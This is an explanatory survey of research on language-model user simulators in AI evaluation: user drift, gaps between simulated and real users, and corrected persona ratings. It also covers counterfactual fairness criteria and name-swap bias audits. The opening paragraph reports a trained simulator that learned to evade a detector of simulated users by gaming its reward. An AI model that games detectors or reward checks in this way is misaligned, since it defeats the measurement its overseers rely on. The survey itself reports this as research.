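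Models prompted to act as users tend to stick to their assigned goal but write like assistants, while models trained for the role sound more natural but drift from the goal. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to get both by rewarding a trained simulator for covering its goal and for evading a detector of simulated users. With a fixed detector, the simulator learned to evade detection within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps.

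In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a new user simulator, a conversation is valid if it covers at least 80% of the goal, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the instructions, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to act as a user, met the detector requirement alone in only 10.2% of conversations. Even the best of these simulators therefore fails a fairly lenient standard more than half the time.

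Simulated users that don't behave like real ones can distort the result of a test. *AutoSim* (2026) studies simulated users of conversational search. A classifier could always tell prompted simulators from real users, whatever the prompt, but it did no better than guessing when the simulator had been trained on real users. On turns where real users found no relevant passage, the prompted simulator found one 57% of the time, which made the search system look better than it was.

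### One persona, two different people

When a language model stands in for a user, changing what the AI says can also change the person the model plays, even if the simulated conversation reads naturally. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two health coaches who talk to the same persona, a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses his exercise and physical condition in technical terms, and the other speaks about physical activity more generally. To keep each conversation coherent, the language model may play a serious athlete with the first coach and someone less active with the second. If the man is more satisfied with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have played someone who is easier to please.

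A real man was or wasn't an athlete before he met the coach, so random assignment gives both coaches the same mix of men. A language model playing the man has only the text so far, and fills in the missing facts from it. In its training data, people who have technical conversations about exercise are more often athletes, so a coach who speaks technically makes the simulated man more likely to be one. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

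Let $\ell$ be the traits stated in the persona, $x$ the person's full set of traits, $a$ the version of the assistant and $Y$ the outcome. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{real experiment:}\quad & E[Y\mid do(a),\ell]=\int E[Y\mid a,x,\ell]\;P(x\mid \ell)\,dx\\
\text{simulated experiment:}\quad & E[Y\mid a,\ell]=\int E[Y\mid a,x,\ell]\;P(x\mid a,\ell)\,dx
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the last factor differs. In the real experiment the mix of people is the same for both versions, but in the simulated one it depends on $a$. Hidden confounding creates the same gap in logs, but here the evaluators chose $a$ themselves, so they may believe they have run a randomized trial.

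Drift can even reverse a result. Suppose half of 30-year-old men are athletes, and the technical coach satisfies 5% more of both athletes and non-athletes than the general coach does. Suppose also that the simulator plays an athlete in 80% of its conversations with the technical coach but only 20% of those with the general coach.

| Share satisfied | Athletes | Others | Real men | Simulated men |
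|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coach | 55% | 85% | 70% | 61% |
| General coach | 50% | 80% | 65% | 74% |

The technical coach is 5 points better but appears 13 points worse. Lin and colleagues show that the true effect equals the observed effect minus the average selection bias, which is the part of the observed effect that comes from comparing different people. Here the true effect is −13 − (−18) = 5 points.

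Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found the same pattern in simulated shopping. They asked GPT-4o-mini, playing a customer, whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they also asked what the customer had paid last time, the answer rose with the current price, although changing today's price can't change what someone paid before. The simulated price of competing products rose too. As the price went up, demand among the simulated customers first rose and then fell, whereas demand in a survey of 991 people fell.

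Describing the customer and the shop in more detail can help, but it can also distort the simulated customers' choices. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its rival and otherwise refused, though real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. In another test, the predictions improved and then worsened as the researchers expanded the description from 14 traits to 30. Adding a trait to a prompt leads the model to give that trait more weight, whereas adjusting for a trait after a human experiment doesn't change how the participants behaved.

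Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was drawn at random. They argue that the usual prompt could mean either "the price happens to be $5", which corresponds to $P(y\mid x)$, or "someone set the price to $5", which corresponds to $P(y\mid do(x))$. Explaining the design reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer as an expert instead of playing the customer, which may account for some of the gain. Training the model on people's survey answers about other types of product helped more. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the share of buyers fell from 53 percentage points to 40 with the new prompt, and to 11 when the researchers also trained the model on these answers. They tested single survey questions, not conversations.

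### Testing for drift

Evaluators can't see which person the language model is simulating, but they can ask the simulated user questions. Lin and colleagues ask about negative control outcomes, a tool from epidemiology. A negative control outcome is one that the intervention can't affect but that depends on the same hidden traits as the outcome being studied. For the health assistant, it could be how long the pain had lasted before the user first wrote. If the candidate's simulated users report longer pain than the old model's, the language model is simulating different people in the two groups.

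The measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

$$
\text{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_z \big|P(z\mid a=1,\ell)-P(z\mid a=0,\ell)\big|
$$

where $z$ runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if both groups answer alike and 1 if their answers never overlap. If 80% of the men who talked to the technical coach say they played competitive sports before, and 20% of the others do, the distance is 0.6. Small samples push it above zero even without drift. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, chance alone gives an average of about 0.10 with 30 conversations per version and 0.25 with five.

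To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues fix more of the traits that the model would otherwise make up:

1. Let each persona talk to both versions several times, then ask the control questions and compute the distance.
2. If the average distance is below a chosen threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the simulated users about a few more traits, such as income or religion.
4. For each persona, pick one set of answers at random from all its conversations with either version. Add it to the persona for both versions and start again.

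Drawing equally from both versions in step 4 keeps the new traits from favoring either one. Each question goes into a separate branch of the conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

The researchers tested this on six language models in three settings. They used 100 personas with 30 trials each for every model except Gemini 3 Flash, which got 10 personas with five trials each. Each persona began with only an age and a sex. In the survey setting, the simulated person read one of two slanted statements about immigration and then rated how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the book and film settings, the simulated person talked to a recommender that was biased for or against a particular title and then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The control questions in all three settings covered citizenship, race, party and ideology. The survey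 setting also included questions about other political priorities, and the book and film settings included one about whether the person had heard of the title.

Most of the models drifted before any adjustment. In the survey setting, adding detail to the personas eventually reduced the distance. But for several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the distance first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It fell once they added religion and then questions closely related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that often employs immigrants. Evaluators usually put generic demographic details into a persona, so a longer list of them could make a comparison worse.

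In the book and film settings, the adjustment worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects of the slanted statements and recommenders changed during the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the final estimates with an experiment on real people, and they caution that a stable estimate may still be biased.

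The choice of control questions also matters. For some models in the book setting, answers to questions about race or party showed little drift, even while the estimated effect was still changing. A question closer to the topic is more sensitive to drift, but the intervention itself may change the answer. For example, one of the slanted statements mentioned national security, so it could change how a real person ranks terrorism as a priority.

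Stronger models may not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues suspect that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring unstated facts. The evidence is mixed. In the film setting, the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little, but one of them, Gemma 3 4B, drifted the most in the survey.

### Labels from finished conversations

Training a simulator on real users' conversations can introduce another causal error if the data include labels describing the users. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of having a language model read each finished conversation and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to write messages that fit the label. But the assistant's bad answers in that conversation may have caused the frustration. A simulator told to play this user will write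 angry messages to a new assistant even if its answers are good.

In one example, a shop's assistant can recommend one of two products. When recommended, the first sells 80% of the time and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations have the label "bought something". A new assistant always recommends the first product, so it should make a sale 80% of the time. However, the simulator still receives the label "bought something" in half of its runs and acts accordingly, so the estimate stays at 50%.

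Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the resulting error compounds over a conversation, much as importance weights do. They suggest labeling only what was true of the user before the conversation began, such as low patience, or having the simulator update the user's mood at each turn based on the conversation so far. A third option is to specify the assistant's policy in the simulator's input. With the first two options, whether the user becomes frustrated depends on how the new assistant behaves, so evaluators can't guarantee that frustration will occur.

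UserLM-2.0 may have a mild form of this problem, because Gul and colleagues extracted each user's goals from a finished conversation. If someone asked for a simpler explanation only because the old assistant had been confusing, the simulator may treat that request as a goal the user had from the start.

### Comparisons with real people

The most extensive comparison so far uses τ-bench, a public test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators facing the same agent.

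Their User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four concern behavior: style, how users share information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the agent. For each behavior, with frequency $M$ among simulated users and $H$ among people, the score is

$$
100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}
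$$

The table shows four of these behaviors for GPT-4o, as shares of the customer's messages.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

GPT-4o scored 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48, for polite wording. The best simulator on the full index, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, a realistic ceiling for simulators.

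Simulated customers tend to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complain, which makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained specifically to simulate users or behave like people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

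The simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was exceeded people's by 55% of the length of the scale. Using the benchmark's automatic check instead wouldn't have helped much, since people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures.

Telling GPT-5 mini about the differences the researchers had found didn't close the gap either. Some of its behaviors became more humanlike, but its index on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

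In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked at differences between groups of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country. Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

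Changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. With American participants, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 points across the difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

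Part of the first gap is a statistical effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so agents could probably succeed at some of the tasks in the lowest group. The errors also partly cancel when averaged. The simulated rates average 50% over the six levels, compared with 45.2% for the American participants, so comparing only the totals would have shown a difference of about five points.

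The next table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34. The error is the average gap between the success rates with real and simulated customers.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
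| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the difference between the two American dialects is statistically significant and grows with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded on 52.1% of the tasks from speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% of those from speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the latter group had only 22 participants. The study shows that one simulator can't stand in for all of these groups, but not whether a persona for each group would do better, because the researchers compared every group with the same generic simulator.

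Simulated conversations also tended to fail for different reasons than real ones. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. A health company that relied on simulated users could therefore work on its model's medical knowledge when the main risk is that worried people leave out a symptom.

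Averages like these don't show whether simulated users are as varied as real ones. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, had a language model describe how the user behaved in thousands of real and simulated conversations about coding and writing. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

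| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Of 24 simulators, Gemini came closest to real users for coding and UserLM-8b for writing. UserLM-8b had an advantage because its training data overlap with the test conversations. For coding, Gemini reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but not terse or commanding ones, and it added many greetings and thanks.

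Many of the simulators resembled each other much more closely than they resembled people, so several of them may agree that a candidate is safe because they all miss the same problem. Mixing two simulators that behave differently helped somewhat. A random mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence for coding from 0.246 to 0.226, still eight times the difference between real users.

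For an evaluation before release, the most relevant question is whether simulated users react correctly to an assistant they were not built on. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents a data set designed to test this. It contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. In about a fifth of them, the assistant was designed to misread keywords, dwell on trivia and search the catalog poorly. Customers reported more frustration with this assistant than with the ordinary one (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38). Evaluators can check whether a simulator built from conversations with only one of the assistants shows a similar change with the other.

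Meshi and colleagues found that simulators trained on real conversations, or shown examples of them in the prompt, adapted more realistically than one given only instructions, though none fully matched people. Customers usually notice when a shopping assistant is bad, but a health assistant's mistakes can sound reasonable. This test doesn't show whether simulated users would believe such mistakes as often as real users do.

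### Correcting simulated ratings with human ones

Some evaluations only need people's opinions of a reply, such as whether it is clear or offensive. Here a small human sample can correct the simulated answers. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, start with persona ratings, which a language model produces when asked to rate a reply as a person of a certain age, sex or background would. They use the doubly robust principle, which combines a prediction with a weighted correction from real data:

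$$
\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1{N_t}\sum_{i}\hat\mu(w_i,\hat y_i)}_{\text{new population}}+\underbrace{\frac1{N_s}\sum_{j}\hat\alpha_j\big(y_j-\hat\mu(w_j,\hat y_j)\big)}_{\text{people who gave ratings}}
$$

Here $w$ describes the rater and the reply, $\hat y$ is the persona rating, $y$ is the human rating, and $\hat\mu$ is a model that predicts $y$ from $w$ and $\hat y$. The weight $\hat\alpha$ is larger for kinds of raters and replies that are more common in the new population, and for people who are less likely to complete a rating. It is zero if the human rating is missing.

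Suppose the health company wants to know how many replies its new users would find confusing. Half of those users will be teenagers, but only a tenth of its human raters are. The prediction model relies on the persona ratings and gives 10% for everyone, so the first term is 10%. That is right for adults, but teenagers find 30% of replies confusing, so the model is 20 points too low for them. Each teenage rater has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, which makes the correction 0.1 × 5 × 20 points = 10 points. The total is 20%, the correct average for the new population.

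Guerdan and colleagues measured how often a 95% confidence interval contained the right answer, averaged over many degrees of mismatch between the raters and the new population.

| Ratings used | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, without correcting for who the raters are | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Both, with the doubly robust correction | 100% | 93% | 86% |

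In this test, only DICES, a collection of safety ratings, contains ratings from real people. For PRISM, GPT-5 generated the ratings that were treated as human. In most of the experiments, the researchers also created the persona ratings by adding errors to the ratings they treated as human. When they used actual language models to generate persona ratings for DICES, those ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's (0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini), but the correction still did better than the method in the third row.

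The method assumes that similar raters in both populations judge similar replies the same way. The transport formula makes the same kind of assumption about outcomes. The method also corrects only opinions about fixed replies, which can differ from behavior. For example, a teenager may rate a warning as clear and then ignore it.

Simulators can also learn to rate an assistant during a conversation. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, 2026) trained models on real users' messages to write a private thought and a score from 1 to 5 before each new message. The largest model's messages resembled real ones much more closely than those of a prompted model of the same size, but its scores matched the reference scores only slightly better (a correlation of 0.45, against 0.42). Those reference scores came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had read the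 real conversations and guessed what the users thought. To correct such scores, a company would need to ask some users directly.

### What teenagers would have to provide

The health company can run a simulation without any data from teenagers, but it needs some to know whether the results are right.

| Method | Data needed from teenagers |
|---|---|
| Persona prompting | Real conversations to check the simulated ones against |
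| Training on real messages | Enough conversations to train on, and others for the check |
| Reducing user drift | A survey of how common the added traits are |
| Corrected persona ratings | Ratings from some teenagers, and the expected mix of users and replies |

The survey in the third row matters because the adjustment takes its new traits from the language model. The adjustment can make the simulated teenagers who talk to the two versions more alike, but they may still differ from real teenagers. Lin and colleagues saw some traits become more or less common overall as they added detail. The ratings in the last row need to include at least a few teenagers, because weighting can't make up for a missing group.

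The company could collect much of this before release. It could ask teenagers, with their parents' permission and under supervision, to describe an invented complaint to both the old model and the candidate, and then say what they would do. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. If the two versions rank differently with people than in simulation, the company should not rely on the simulated ranking.

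Teenagers who pretend to be ill may behave differently from those who are in pain or embarrassed, and sessions with them would produce no data on harm. A simulation can't provide those data either. If a simulated teenager with appendicitis decides to wait, the language model also has to make up how the illness develops, so a harm rate from these conversations depends on that model's medical assumptions as well as on the candidate's advice.

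## Counterfactual fairness

A system can do well on average and still treat some people worse because of the group they belong to. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that applies to one person at a time. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if its probability distribution would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Write $A$ for the group, $X$ for the other recorded traits, $U$ for the unrecorded background factors and $\hat Y$ for the decision. The condition is

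$$
P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)
$$

for every decision $y$ and every other group $a'$. The left side describes the decision for the person as she is. The right side is a strict counterfactual. Her background factors stay the same, but her group changes, and with it everything that the group affects, including the traits that the system uses.

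Suppose a health assistant asks users to rate their pain from 1 to 10 and sends everyone who reports 7 or more to a doctor. True severity, on the same scale, is spread evenly from 3 to 10 among both northerners and southerners. Northerners report it accurately, but southerners have grown up playing down their pain and report two points less. A southern woman with a severity of 8 reports 6, and the assistant tells her to wait. If she had been a northerner, she would have reported 8 and the assistant would have sent her to a doctor.

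The decision is unfair to her even though the assistant doesn't know where she comes from, so deleting the group label doesn't help. The assistant would be fair if it added two points to every southerner's report, but it needs the label to do that. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example in which members of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, so an insurer that sets prices by color alone overcharges that race. In a linear model, a prediction based on both color and race is fair, because the effect of race on color cancels out.

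Demographic parity, a simpler criterion, requires only that each decision be equally common in every group. The third rule in the table satisfies it by sending the wrong southerners to a doctor.

| Rule | Northerners sent to a doctor | Southerners sent to a doctor | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send those who report 7 or more | 50% | 25% | No |
| The same, after adding 2 points for southerners | 50% | 50% | Yes |
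| Send northerners who report 7 or more and southerners who report 4 or less | 50% | 50% | No |

Counterfactual fairness can reduce a predictor's accuracy somewhat. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and admission test scores, so their fair predictors used only estimates of the unrecorded factors behind those results. Their typical error was 0.918 or 0.929, depending on the causal model, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The researchers compared the predictors' fairness using counterfactual students generated from one of their own causal models, so the comparison doesn't show whether that model is right.

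### Bounds and sensitivity

The pain example has a clear answer because every southerner subtracts exactly two points. Assistant logs that contain only reported pain would look the same if some southerners subtracted more and others less, as long as the overall distribution of reports didn't change. A southerner who reports 6 might then have reported anything from 3 to 10 as a northerner. Learned causal models have this problem with individual counterfactuals.

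Evaluators can still calculate bounds. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, credit Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) with bounds for counterfactual fairness, and *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) gives a version for systems that learn which option to recommend. In simplified form, it is

$$
\min_b\,E[\hat Y\mid a',b,z]\;\le\;E[\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}\mid x,a]\;\le\;\max_b\,E[\hat Y\mid a',b,z]
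$$

where $b$ runs over the possible values of the traits that group membership affects, and $z$ stands for the traits it doesn't affect. In other words, evaluators try every value the person might have had and take the lowest and highest results.

Suppose a less rigid assistant recommends a doctor to 20% of people who report less than 7 and to 90% of the others. A southerner who reports 6 has a 20% chance of getting the recommendation, and as a northerner would have had a chance between 20% and 90%, so the unfairness could be anywhere from 0 to 70 percentage points. If the two rates were 20% and 25%, it could be at most 5 points. The bounds are therefore narrow for a system that makes little use of the affected traits, and a developer can find out how much it uses them by running the system. But someone has to decide which traits belong in $b$, and leaving one out could make the bounds wrong.

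*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds from the causal models that fit both the diagram and the data. It needs to consider only hidden factors with a limited number of possible values, because these can represent both the data and the counterfactual. The bounds should widen as the analyst assumes less.

A sensitivity analysis starts from a predictor that is fair under one causal model and measures how unfair it would be if that model had left something out. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, return to the law students. Their first causal model says that race affects earlier grades and test scores, that grades affect test scores, and that the unexplained parts of the two are independent. A hidden factor such as family income could break the independence by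 raising both. The analysis has four steps:

1. Fit the fair predictor $f$, which uses only the unexplained parts $\hat\epsilon$, under the first model.
2. Assume a correlation $p$ between the unexplained parts and fit the causal model again.
3. With the new model, calculate the grades and test score each student would have had as a member of another group, and work out the unexplained parts $\hat\epsilon'$ as the first model would.
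4. Compare the predictions:

$$
\text{unfairness}=\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(\hat\epsilon_i)-f(\hat\epsilon_i')\big)^2
$$

With more than two traits, the method searches for the worst combination of correlations below a limit that an expert has to choose, as with $\Lambda$ for hidden confounding.

On the law school data, the fair predictor's unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9. It stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with race and one without. Data from a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service gave the same ordering. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured unfairness differently for the two kinds of predictor. They scored the fair predictor by how much its predictions changed when a person's race was changed in the model, and the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair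 predictor's. They also kept the general form of the equations fixed, so the analysis covers only one way the causal model could be wrong.

### Fairness under a set decision

Fairness research also uses "counterfactual" for a change in the decision rather than in the person's group. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) studies tools that help child-abuse hotlines decide which families to investigate. Developers usually train such tools on what happened after past calls, for example whether someone reported the family again within six months. If an investigation helped a family, that family looks safe in the data, even though it would have been at high risk without the investigation.

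Coston and colleagues judge a tool against $Y^0$, which is 1 if a reported family would be reported again without an investigation. One of their measures is the counterfactual true positive rate, $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y^0=1)$, the share of families with $Y^0=1$ that the tool flags. To check fairness, evaluators compare such rates between groups.

In a hypothetical case, there are 100 at-risk families in the north and 100 in the south. Staff investigated half of the southern families and none of the northern ones, and every investigation prevented a new report. The tool flags 80 of the northern families, 40 of the 50 southern families that staff didn't investigate, and 10 of the 50 they investigated.

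| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged among families reported again | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Share flagged among all at-risk families | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The tool is equally good for both groups by the usual measure, but the hotline would miss half of the at-risk families in the south if it relied on the tool from now on.

In practice, nobody knows $Y^0$ for a family that staff investigated. Coston and colleagues therefore use doubly robust estimation, which in its standard form replaces $Y^0$ with

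$$
\varphi_i=\hat\mu_0(x_i)+\frac{1-t_i}{1-\hat\pi(x_i)}\big(y_i-\hat\mu_0(x_i)\big)
$$

where $\hat\mu_0$ is the predicted risk without an investigation, $\hat\pi$ the estimated probability of one, $t_i$ is 1 if staff investigated, and $y_i$ is 1 if someone reported the family again.

This value can be negative or greater than 1 for a single family, so only totals and averages over many families are meaningful. The true positive rate for a group is the sum of $\varphi_i$ over its flagged families divided by the sum over all its families.

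The method assumes overlap, meaning that staff have some chance of leaving each kind of family uninvestigated, and no hidden confounding. Coston and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for hotlines, where the data cover most of the information staff use, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it. They prove that a tool can be fair by both the usual and the counterfactual measures only under strong conditions. In their experiments, existing methods for making a tool fairer by the usual measure made it less fair by the counterfactual one.

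They also explain why the criterion of Kusner and colleagues is rarely used for such tools. It requires either a complete causal model or the removal of important information such as a family's history. It could also harm the people it is meant to protect, because someone who faces discrimination may really be at higher risk. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives the example of a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair score could help her get a loan, but her business would still be more likely to fail. Silva, who co-wrote the paper by Kusner and colleagues, argues that society should then share the cost of failure instead of leaving it to the applicant.

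### Swapping a name in the prompt

Evaluators of language models usually apply the idea by changing a name or a stated identity in the prompt and comparing the replies. This requires no causal model of society, because they can run the language model on both versions. Write $n$ for the name and $m$ for the rest of the message. The two comparisons are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{name swap:}\quad & \pi(r\mid n,m)\ \text{ and }\ \pi(r\mid n',m)\\
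\text{counterfactual fairness:}\quad & \pi(r\mid n,m)\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{m'}\pi(r\mid n',m')\,P(M_{A\leftarrow a'}=m'\mid n,m,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $M_{A\leftarrow a'}$ is the message the same person would have written as a member of the other group. The swap changes a few characters of text. It leaves the wording, the topic, the spelling and the symptoms that the user thought worth mentioning exactly as they were. In the pain example, a test that replaced a southern name with a northern one would leave "my pain is a 6" in place. The assistant would give the same answer and pass, although it is unfair to southerners.

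*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports a large audit of this kind by OpenAI. The researchers studied fairness toward the person using the chatbot, rather than toward people it might rank, such as job applicants. ChatGPT can store a user's name and access it in later conversations, so they could generate replies to the same message as if it came from Mary or from John. They used only the first message of each chat, for the same reason that replay stops after one reply.

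The audit covered six models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini and about 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into 66 tasks. It also compared pairs of replies, without labels showing which name went with which reply, and assessed whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

Chance alone can produce such pairs. Suppose a model suggests an engineering project half the time and an education project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the man gets engineering and the woman education, and in another quarter it is the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the second kind from the first:

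$$
H=E_x\big[h_F(x)-h_R(x)\big]
$$

where $h_F$ is the rate of pairs that match the stereotype for prompt $x$, and $h_R$ the rate of pairs that reverse it. In this example, $H$ is zero.

For gender, $H$ was below 0.1% on randomly chosen prompts. It was highest on open-ended tasks. It exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story, but was below 1% on every task for the other models. The researchers found no significant difference in reply quality by gender or race. Across four models, biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large before reinforcement learning as in the finished model.

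These figures depend on the judge and on how the model learns the name. In a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-4o's ratings for gender correlated at 0.86 with the average of human ratings. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White, so the audit is weaker evidence about racial stereotypes. Measured bias was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile written by the user.

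Eloundou and colleagues state that their method can't detect bias related to how people write or what they write about. They cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users described as less educated or less fluent in English. Swapping names also wouldn't reveal the gap between American dialects that Seshadri and colleagues found, because it leaves the dialect unchanged.

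All six models in the audit are now old, but the method is still in use. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a procedure called CAFFE, based on software testing. Each test case specifies the purpose of the prompt, the conversation around it, the variants to compare, the test environment and the largest acceptable difference. CAFFE generates the variants and measures how similar the replies are in meaning.

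Fixing the threshold in advance prevents testers from choosing one that suits the results. But two replies to the same name also differ, so the threshold means little unless it is compared with that variation. A small change that matters may also barely affect a similarity score. "See a doctor today" and "see a doctor this week" are close in meaning, but the difference could be fatal for someone with appendicitis.

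### Is it only demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is in effect the same as demographic parity. They first argue that a counterfactually fair decision depends only on background factors, which are independent of the group in the usual causal models, so the decision is also independent of the group and satisfies demographic parity. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, define its output as the background factor, and define a "new" predictor that outputs that factor. Changing the group doesn't change the factor, so the predictor is counterfactually fair under this causal model.

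Silva accepts the first argument for the simplest kind of causal model, but the argument fails for other kinds. For example, if southerners found the assistant through a clinic for the chronically ill, southern users would be sicker on average, even though being southern didn't make them sicker, and a fair assistant would send more of them to a doctor.

He rejects the converse because calling a number a "background factor" doesn't make it one. The third rule for the pain example satisfies parity and would count as fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction. Yet under that rule, a southerner with a severity of 8 is told to wait but would be sent to a doctor if they were a northerner.

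Silva's own counterexample uses a trait that follows a bell curve in each group. Rescale it so that the mean is 0 and the variance 1 in both groups, and use the result as the score. The score satisfies demographic parity. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores that one person would have in the two groups. Someone who scores $x$ in her own group would have, in the other,

$$
\text{an average score of } \rho x, \text{ with variance } 1-\rho^2
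$$

If $\rho=1$, her score would be the same in the other group and the predictor is fair. If $\rho=0.5$, a person who scores 2 would on average score 1 in the other group. No data can reveal $\rho$, because each person belongs to only one group.

Unlike Silva, Rosenblatt and Witter allow themselves to choose the causal model. They acknowledge earlier work by Nilforoshan and colleagues showing that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is given. Silva's objection is the relevant one for an evaluator, who wants to know about the actual causes. Parity is still a useful first check because, if background factors are independent of the group, a system that violates parity can't be counterfactually fair.

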